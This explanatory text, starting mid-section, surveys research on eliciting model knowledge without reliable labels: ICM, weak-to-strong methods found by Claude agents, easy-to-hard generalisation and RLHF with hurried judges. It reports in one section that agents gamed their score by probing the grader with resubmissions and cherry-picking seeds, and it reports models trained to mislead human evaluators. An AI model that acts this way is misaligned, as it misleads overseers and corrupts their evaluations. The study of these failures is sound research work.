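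U = α × Σ log P(each label, given all the others) − I.

I is the number of contradictions among the labels, and α is a weight that usually starts at 50. The researchers supply only simple rules about what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct, and two replies cannot each be better than the other.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Marking only the second and fourth as true avoids contradictions and fits the model's concept of "harmless". If the model assigns each of these labels a probability of 0.9, the score is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. But marking every claim as true is an even simpler pattern,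 and the model might assign each of those labels a probability of 0.95, which gives about −10. The two contradictions, each counted in both directions, subtract another 4, so the useless labelling still gets the higher score, about −14.

These probabilities are invented, but Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions. To fix these, their search also tries every consistent combination of the two conflicting labels and keeps the best.

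The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score. It may also keep one that lowers the score, with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. At a temperature of 10, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by five points, but at 1 the chance is below 1%. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels even if the first steps lower the score.

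### Results against correct answers and human labels

The researchers used Meta's openly released Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. They also trained the same models on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. The table gives accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

| Task | Trained on correct answers | Trained on crowdworkers' labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels |
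|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Training on ICM's labels scored within about a point of training on correct answers wherever correct answers existed. On Alpaca, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels by 2.5 points. However, the Alpaca answer key is a majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person, so the result shows only that the ICM model was better at predicting what a small panel would approve.

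The blog task gives the clearest evidence that ICM can exceed a human judge. Wen and colleagues chose it because language models are far better at it than people. Five annotators got only 60% right on a sample of the test questions. Prompting the model with their labels did not bring out most of its ability, but ICM almost matched the model that had seen correct answers.

ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, in which students filtered out random errors and copied predictable ones. The likely explanation is that ICM's predictable errors are the model's own, so training on them teaches it no new mistakes. Random errors make the rule harder to learn, especially when the model sees only the examples that fit into a prompt.

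As a larger test, the researchers trained two chat assistants from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. One learned from a reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled comparisons, and the other from a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The assistants did equally well on average, but the ICM assistant was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. A reward model for Claude Opus 4, not experts, scored the assistants.

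The current version of *Unsupervised Elicitation* makes more modest claims than the original announcement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. But with the stronger Sonnet 4, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing.

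Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one, the "better" poem, contained the word "sun". The model had to pick the better poem without being told of this preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because the sun plays no part in how the model judges poems. ICM can bring out only concepts that are already *salient*, or prominent, in the model.

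### Simpler methods and trouble repeating the result

ICM takes a lot of compute because the model reconsiders all the labels so far at every step. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried less compute-intensive methods on the same tasks. One method takes the untrained model's first guesses, removes contradictions and fine-tunes the model on the result. On Alpaca and the maths task, this worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, but on TruthfulQA it did not. Another method, *bootstrapping*, uses the model's guesses as the solved examples in its next prompt, then repeats the process with the improved guesses.

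On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of the accuracy it reached with correctly labelled examples. An example can evidently help by showing the model what kind of answer to give, even if the answer is wrong. Random labels helped less in maths, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels.

These results suggest that the benchmarks were not a hard test of ICM. Correct labels also regained their advantage when there was more than ten times as much training data. Fine-tuning on correct labels then gained about ten percentage points on Alpaca and maths, while the unsupervised methods gained less, did not change or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets.

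They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small ones. Using the published code and settings that the original team had confirmed, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required knowing the correct answers. Other researchers told them of similar problems. One member of the original team had independently reproduced the findings with different code and another model. The method can therefore work, but it appears to be fragile.

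The TruthfulQA result is also weakened because some information from the correct answers leaked into a method that was supposed to use none. The consistency rule used the answer key to group answers that were all true or all false, and the model had to give every answer in a group the same label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host a national government, and it comes with several wrong answers. If the model correctly labelled one of them false, it automatically got the rest right.

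### Nine Claude agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to combine a student's knowledge with weak labels. They used two openly available Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The three test sets covered choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and judging whether a piece of code was correct.

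Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The research group EleutherAI had similarly limited success. Of the changes it tried, only the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. They proposed methods, wrote the code, trained the models and shared their findings on a forum. The work cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the student's internal activity. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human result.

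The comparison favours the agents, since the people were adjusting four known methods while the agents could invent as many as they liked. The agents could also submit test-set predictions as often as they wanted and receive a PGR each time. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a *validation set*, the data developers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts and probably somewhat too high.

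### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

One of the discovered methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of question and combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction.

Suppose the teacher has labelled reply A as better than reply B. The method first asks the untrained student which is better, using several wordings and presenting the replies in both orders. Say that the student gives A a 20% chance of being better. The method then looks at how confident the teacher was, how strongly the student leaned, how much its answers varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed. From these features it estimates how the teacher behaves on similar questions. Perhaps the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A really is better, and 40% of the time when B is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,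 gives

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30.

The student therefore trains on a label that favours B by 70 to 30, even though the teacher chose A. If the teacher had been more reliable on such questions, picking A 95% of the time when A was better and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the label would have favoured A with a probability of 83%. If the teacher had picked A half the time in either case, its choice would have carried no information, and the probability of A would have stayed at the student's original 20%.

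After training on the corrected labels, the student gives new predictions. The method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and correct the labels again, and runs this cycle twice. If the student now gives A a 10% chance and the teacher's estimated reliability stays the same, the corrected probability of A falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

The method has to estimate the teacher's reliability without knowing any correct answers. It chooses the reliability figures that make the teacher's labels most probable, using the student's predictions as evidence of the correct answers. If the teacher often disagrees with the student on some kind of question, the method will rate the teacher as unreliable on those questions. This works well if the student is usually right, but a teacher who has noticed something the student gets wrong will be rated just as unreliable as one who is guessing.

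### Transfer to mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers applied two of the methods found on the chat data to the other test sets. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half that. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

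A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies were more helpful. It gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one that estimates the teacher's reliability.

Sonnet 4's untrained preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. If the student in the example had given A a 50% chance instead of 20%, Bayes' rule would have given A a 64% chance and left the teacher's choice in place. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

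### How the agents gamed the score

The agents were trying to raise PGR, and found several ways to do it without drawing out the student's knowledge. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On the coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the programs on them, which revealed the correct labels without using the teacher or the student.

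Some agents exploited the scoring system. They changed their prediction for one test question, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR rose. If it did, the new prediction was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least certain about. In another case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next model.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar data didn't always help, because the methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also scored well on the harder problems set aside for testing. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

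The agents resemble a model trained on a flawed judge's approval, except that their score came from correct answers. Even so, a high score did not establish that an agent had found a good method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner redesigned the scoring. Their agents worked on ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents had to submit a trained model instead of predictions, a second AI read their code before it could run, and one test for each fault was hidden from them. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the gains did not generalise.

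Those safeguards need a trustworthy test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such test exists for the most important parts of alignment research, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. People make systematic errors on these questions, so agents trained on human approval would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could train agents for such work, but a solution found by maximising PGR would first have to work on tasks where nobody can calculate PGR.

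### Who supplied the answers?

The blog experiment shows that we may learn little about the judge from a high PGR. The ICM model used none of the annotators' labels, yet it scored 79.7%. With the annotators (60%) as the weak supervisor and the model trained on correct answers (80.5%) as the ceiling, its PGR is 19.7 / 20.5, or 0.96.

The agents' methods all used the teacher's labels, but in very different ways.

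| Method | PGR | What the teacher's labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and evolutionary search | 0.93 | Decide which direction of the probe means "better", and help in an initial round of training |
| Estimated reliability | 0.78 | Count as evidence, which the student's opinion can outweigh |
| Filter by fit | 0.75 | Train the student, but only the half that best fits its internal representations |
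| Confident labels first | 0.68 | Train the student, starting with the half about which the teacher was most confident |

The method with a PGR of 0.93 comes closest to using the judge only to identify the task. Its probe separates the replies into two groups but does not show which group is better, so the method chooses the ordering that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. A teacher that was right 55% of the time would usually be enough for this. The remaining steps rely mostly on the student. After the initial training, the method makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its verdicts more confident and keep them the same when the two replies are swapped.

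If the judge only has to name the task, its mistakes on individual questions hardly matter, but it can't correct the student either. Suppose a novice recognises poems about the sun 80% of the time, and a student that relies on its own idea of a good poem is right 50% of the time. The student does worse because the method ignores the novice's labels, which contained the only information about what was wanted. With a ceiling of 100%, the PGR is (50 − 80) / (100 − 80), or −1.5.

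Naming the task can be enough when the model already knows several versions of it, but only if the model has a clear and accurate idea of what the name refers to. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how different groups of people would answer survey questions. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats or Republicans, and the search found a set of answers that fitted together for that group. With these answers as solved examples, the model predicted real opinions about as well as it did with examples from the surveys (81.9% accuracy against 81.0% on a set of American questions). But the inferred answers did not help significantly for political independents or for people in Nigeria and Russia, and they made predictions about Brazilians worse.

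### When the most consistent belief is not the one wanted

ICM's score does not measure whether labels are true. Labels that record what most people believe could be just as predictable and free of contradictions as labels that record the facts, so ICM could find the human simulator of the vault argument as easily as the direct translator. The evolutionary search does not measure truth either. A student that always preferred the longer reply would be perfectly confident and would give the same verdict if the replies were swapped.

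The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against this worry, because its questions are about common misconceptions and the labels mostly followed the facts. However, the leak from the answer key weakens this evidence.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked a model which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and added that a professor favoured a particular answer, which they had chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and an altered verb tense by less than two, probably because the model attends more to a professor's opinion than to grammar.

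Another test used politicians' claims, each labelled for factual accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning. When it asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy. The methods found whatever was most prominent in the model, even though the prompt had named the task. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping and several kinds of probe but not ICM or fine-tuning, so this is strong evidence about the general approach but only indirect evidence about ICM.

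With their methods, the model was also about as confident in political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as in solutions to maths problems, so a developer could not have used its confidence to tell when the labels were meaningless. Developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

Repeatedly training a model on its own opinions can strengthen its mistaken beliefs. In one common method, a model answers a problem many times and reinforcement learning rewards the most frequent answer. If 60% of its attempts give 12 and 40% give 15, training pushes it towards 12 whether or not 12 is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose and later fell with every such method tested. The timing of the fall depended mainly on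 how well the model's initial confidence matched the truth. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that accuracy became stable when the wrong majority answers were removed from training, which suggests that those answers were the main cause of the fall, but removing them required the answer key.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why these methods work. They favour behaviour that is already probable under the pretrained model, so the supervision comes from its pretraining text, which contains many of the misconceptions a novice judge has. Removing the novice's labels therefore removes one source of these errors but leaves the pretraining text as another.

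A few human labels can fill some of the gaps. For groups that ICM represented poorly, Mahbub and colleagues collected people's answers to the questions the model was least certain about. These helped substantially more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. But this way of choosing questions will miss errors that the model makes with confidence. To find those, somebody has to check answers in which the model appears confident.

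## Training on easy problems and a few expert labels

Developers can also avoid a novice's mistakes by asking for labels only on problems the novice is likely to get right. Someone who can't mark university physics may still mark school physics almost perfectly. The developers then train the model on the school questions and rely on it to apply what it learned to the university ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, the weak supervisor had labelled problems of every difficulty, including many it couldn't solve.

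### From school questions to university questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tried this with school science questions, high-school and college exam questions, trivia and maths word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflected difficulty for humans: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how hard a question was for other language models to learn. The hardest questions on one measure were often not the hardest on another, but the main model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure.

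That model was Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the researchers did not change the model and only put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, they trained it lightly on 160 examples. They then tested it on hard questions and calculated

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions with easy examples, hard examples and no examples. If it scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard (college) examples and 58% with easy (high-school) examples, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The baseline is the strong model's own untrained score, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor's score.

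Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100%, but the share fell when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college science and maths, eighth-grade questions recovered 74% and third-grade questions 57%. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same money on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On the college questions, easy labels with 10% errors also did better than hard labels with 20% errors.

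Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and did so about equally well whatever their difficulty. Ten school questions can't teach a model college chemistry. They also could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions during its original training, in which case it could have answered from memory without generalising from the easy examples.

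### Marking hard solutions after practising on easy ones

Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns to mark easy solutions might be able to mark hard ones too. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They used questions and solutions from levels 1 to 3, but only questions from levels 4 and 5. They used the easy solutions to train reward models, most of which scored each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer.

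They first used these reward models to choose among many attempts at a problem, taking a vote in which answers from higher-scoring attempts counted more. This beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. Reward models also helped in programming. A model with 34 billion parameters, trained only on introductory problems, fully solved 6% of interview-level problems in one attempt. When a reward model with the same limited training picked the best of 16 attempts, the figure rose to 10.7%.

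Sun and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. Their best model with seven billion parameters solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five difficulty levels. The difference is five problems and could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. The voting and programming results are therefore better evidence of carry-over from easy to hard problems than the 34.0% figure.

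The researchers chose not to report the share of the gap recovered, because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on problems of every level. With ordinary fine-tuning, training only on easy problems lowered scores slightly. Their larger model scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on every level.

### Later tests

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They ranked the questions in six datasets using the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models. Their formula comes from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

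P = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)).

This is the formula that reward models use to compare two clips, with ability and difficulty in place of the clips' totals. Kordi and colleagues chose the values that best fit the recorded answers, then divided each dataset into ten groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training on problems of one difficulty level helped most on problems of similar difficulty. On one set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but got worse from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the training and test problems differed widely in difficulty, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

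This is good evidence that a narrow range of difficulty makes poor training data, but it doesn't show how much of the possible gain is lost by training on easy data. The researchers had no separate test questions for the group they trained on, so they couldn't measure how much training on the hardest group would have improved performance on equally hard questions. Their models had also already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been little unused ability left for fine-tuning to bring out. On the school science questions, training on one difficulty group hardly ever improved performance on another.

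They also found that human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to how difficult problems were for models. The human measure matters more for overseeing AI because it determines which problems a novice can label. If the two are nearly unrelated, those problems will include many that are hard for the model, which makes the approach more promising. This may partly explain why Hase and colleagues got better results.

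Studies of reinforcement learning also disagree. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier levels failed on harder ones, while training on hard levels transferred to easy ones. But in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that a student model learning from a teacher's feedback on its own answers generally did better with a broad mixture of maths problems than with only very easy or very hard ones.

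What the model learned before this training may explain some of the disagreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with as few as eight problems. A small Qwen model with extensive earlier training in maths gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard maths test before its training score levelled off. A Llama model without that earlier training levelled off much sooner and gained 10.8 points. Small training sets worked less well, and wrong labels did more damage, for Llama models and for Qwen on unfamiliar problems about graphs. Easy data therefore seems to work best when the model already knows the subject. Rahman's and Kordi's teams tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, which were far less capable than today's leading ones, so these results may understate what a leading model would carry over.

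### Two rules that agree on every easy problem

Suppose schoolchildren label which of two decimals is larger. They get pairs such as 0.3 and 0.7 right, but many think 0.35 is larger than 0.8 because 35 is larger than 8. The developers know this, so they keep only pairs with the same number of digits, where every label is correct.

One model learns to compare the numbers' values. Another learns to compare the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. Both match every label in the training data, choosing 0.7 over 0.3 and 0.62 over 0.48. Given 0.8 and 0.35, the first model correctly chooses 0.8, but the second chooses 0.35, as the children would.

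If the developers had kept the children's labels on unequal pairs, the second model would have had the higher training score. Removing those pairs removes the reward for copying the children's mistake, but nothing in the remaining data favours the correct rule. Which rule the model learns depends on which is easier for it to learn, and therefore on its earlier training. A modern language model would surely learn the correct rule here because its training text contains so much arithmetic. We can be less sure about subjects where that text often repeats people's misconceptions and rarely states the truth. The second model is in effect a human simulator, and the easy pairs can't reveal this because the children label all of them correctly.

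The experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" is only partly reassuring, because Mallen and colleagues had also trained those models on correct answers to hard questions.

Even an automatic check on every answer may not determine which rule a model learns. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can keep earning rewards for correct answers while relying on wrong intermediate steps. Rahman and colleagues saw something like this in their Llama models, which reached a perfect training score sooner than their Qwen models but did worse on new problems, and often wrote reasoning that did not support their answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning made it generalise much better, whereas fine-tuning it on final solutions alone did not.

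In the decimals example, a correct label for the pair 0.8 and 0.35 would show which rule a model had learned. A few expert labels on hard cases could therefore be more useful than thousands of extra labels on easy ones.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and good ones. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a cheap one 10 cents. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the cheap labels. The student, a model with eight billion parameters, trained on those first and then on the good ones. The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three sets of two-choice questions.

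| Budget | Accuracy, % | Cheap labels, % of all labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100 |
| $65 | 70 | 100 |
| $257 | 77 | 90 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0 |

On a very small budget, buying only cheap labels worked best, because a handful of accurate ones couldn't train the student properly. On a large budget, cheap labels were a waste. In between, a mixture worked best. At $257, the best mixture was about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, with a little over half the money spent on the accurate ones. Once the student had learned most of what it could from cheap labels, spending more on accurate ones helped it more.

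Putting two solved examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to five points at negligible cost, and it made little difference whether their labels were correct. The researchers also tried buying good labels only for the questions the student was least certain about. This seemed to help slightly at $257, but the difference was within the margin of error.

More capable student models needed fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 correct labels drew out most of the knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters, but even 1,024 were not always enough for a model with eight billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. This is encouraging for expert supervision of advanced models, though GPT-4o mini may have had other training that made such questions easy.

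The right balance for real novices may be quite different. At the prices given earlier, an oncologist's label could cost tens of thousands of times as much as a non-specialist's quick comparison, not ten times as much. Human errors are also probably easier for a student to copy than a small model's, so correcting them might take far more good labels. Mallen and Belrose tested only questions with two possible answers and did not try to reach accuracies above 99%, which high-stakes uses may require.

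### Expert critiques of stories and research plans

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks with no answer key. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed critique of each piece and scoring it out of 100. A copy of the model being trained served as the routine judge, or *proxy*.

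The model trains on the proxy's scores for a while. The expert then reviews a fresh sample of the model's work, the researchers use the expert's critiques to update the proxy, and training resumes. To find the upper limit, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This used on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

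Both models exploited the unaided proxy. Within a few hundred training steps, the proxy's scores were still high but the expert's had begun to fall. Even when the researchers used the expert to choose the best stopping point, training on the unaided proxy recovered only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for research plans.

The researchers tried giving the proxy examples of the expert's marking and marking guides based on the expert's critiques, but these helped only modestly. For stories, they recovered up to 35% of the gain with about a fiftieth of the expert reviews. For research plans, they did no better than the unaided proxy. After several updates to the marking guide, the proxy gave nearly every story close to the top score, so its scores could no longer guide the training.

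Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques worked much better. For research plans, it recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the reviews. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the reviews, and the whole gain with a third. Even the smaller schedule for research plans began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert spent an hour on each plan, the first batch alone would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

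The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When the researchers fine-tuned a proxy on the expert's scores alone, the story-writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even though this proxy had learned from as many reviews as the best one. A proxy trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both. Unlike a score, a critique explains what is wrong with a story. But the critiques may not account for the whole difference, because the proxies trained on them also wrote out an assessment before scoring, while the scores-only proxy gave a score immediately.

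Full recovery here means that the model pleased the expert as much as one trained directly on the expert's scores, not that the stories were good. Direct training eventually made the models' output repetitive, so the expert was not a perfect judge either, and the researchers had to choose by hand when to stop training. They ran each method only once or twice.

### What a stand-in task has to satisfy

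Easy problems are one example of a *training proxy*, a task that developers can check and use in place of the one they care about. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether an AI is honest. Few people could reliably judge such a design, so developers might instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem closely related, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why AI systems behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results accurately and still design bad experiments.

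Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of training works only if good performance on the stand-in reliably indicates good performance on the true task. Both this link and the model's performance must hold up in real use, where the material will differ from that used in training.

Transfer between two kinds of task can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model either on maths problems with an automatic check or on ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model. Chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did (79.2% against 79.8% on one test). But maths training raised the model's win rate on a conversation test from 4.3% to only 29.9%, compared with 61.2% for chat training. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached no more than 30.3%.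 However, another language model judged the conversations, so chat training may have gained part of its advantage by teaching the model what judges like. Chat training still did better, by 77.0% to 62.8%, on a separate test that corrected for length and formatting.

In Ye and Benton's experiments, agreement between the proxy and the expert fell as training changed the model's output, and each update to the proxy restored some of it. The researchers also restarted training from the untrained story-writing model, using proxies from different stages of the process. The proxy that had learned only from the untrained model's stories could not recover the full gain, but later versions, which had also seen stories from partly trained models, could. Agreement at the start was not enough to predict the outcome, and the proxy and expert sometimes still agreed to some extent while the expert's scores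 were falling.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the original link than about changes between training and use, because developers can keep training a model on the material it receives in use. Ye and Benton's updates support this, but those updates needed an expert who could judge the new work. If nobody can judge a task reliably, continued training would use the same flawed feedback.

A change in form can hurt the model's own performance more than a change in difficulty. The models in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* had more trouble applying a procedure to problems in a different form than to harder problems in the familiar one, although training on the different forms in two stages helped considerably. A model trained on tidy exam questions might therefore struggle with the same problems when they come up during a research project.

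Developers can't measure carry-over directly if they can't judge the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The results are known, but the model can't have memorised them, which avoids the problem Hase and colleagues could not rule out. Researchers could train models on different stand-in tasks and see which helped most with the finished projects. However, these projects leave out questions that people have not settled, which are the ones where developers would most need a stand-in.

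## Reinforcement learning against hurried human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on substitutes for human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the models' output on two tasks was correct. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved something wrong. The study combined training with human evaluation, whereas experiments that use small models as supervisors involve no people, and Bowman and colleagues' trial with people did not train a model on their answers.

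The training made the output more convincing but hardly more correct. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. A later critique traces much of the effect to text that the paper's code left out.

### Stories judged in three minutes and programs in ten

The reading task used QuALITY, the test on long stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues used in their trial. Wen and colleagues cut each question from four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

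Both models had seven billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned them on 531 answers with arguments for the stories and 2,148 programs for the coding problems. They then used reinforcement learning on these starting models to produce the trained models.

For the stories, the team hired 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, they hired ten students who knew Python well, most of them in computer science or electronic engineering. They had started with 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model. The evaluators were novices mainly because they had little time. They had three minutes for a question about a story and ten for a program, and the programmers could write and run their own tests.

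Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. The study covered 250 questions per task and took 150 hours of human work.

### Three substitutes for human approval

In place of human ratings, Wen and colleagues used three automatic rewards, two for the stories and one for the programs.

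The *general* reward came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and choose the better reply. The *task-specific* reward came from a model trained on 8,525 human verdicts about answers and arguments like those it would score. People gave these verdicts without a time limit in an earlier experiment, in which AI models debated the same kind of stories.

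No comparable collection of verdicts existed for programs. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

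Training did not use the evaluators' verdicts. To fool the evaluators, a model had to learn something that worked on people who had never given it feedback, which is harder than exploiting a quirk of one reward model.

### More approval without more correct answers

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
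| Change in correctness, points | −1.8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Evaluators' error rate, % | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
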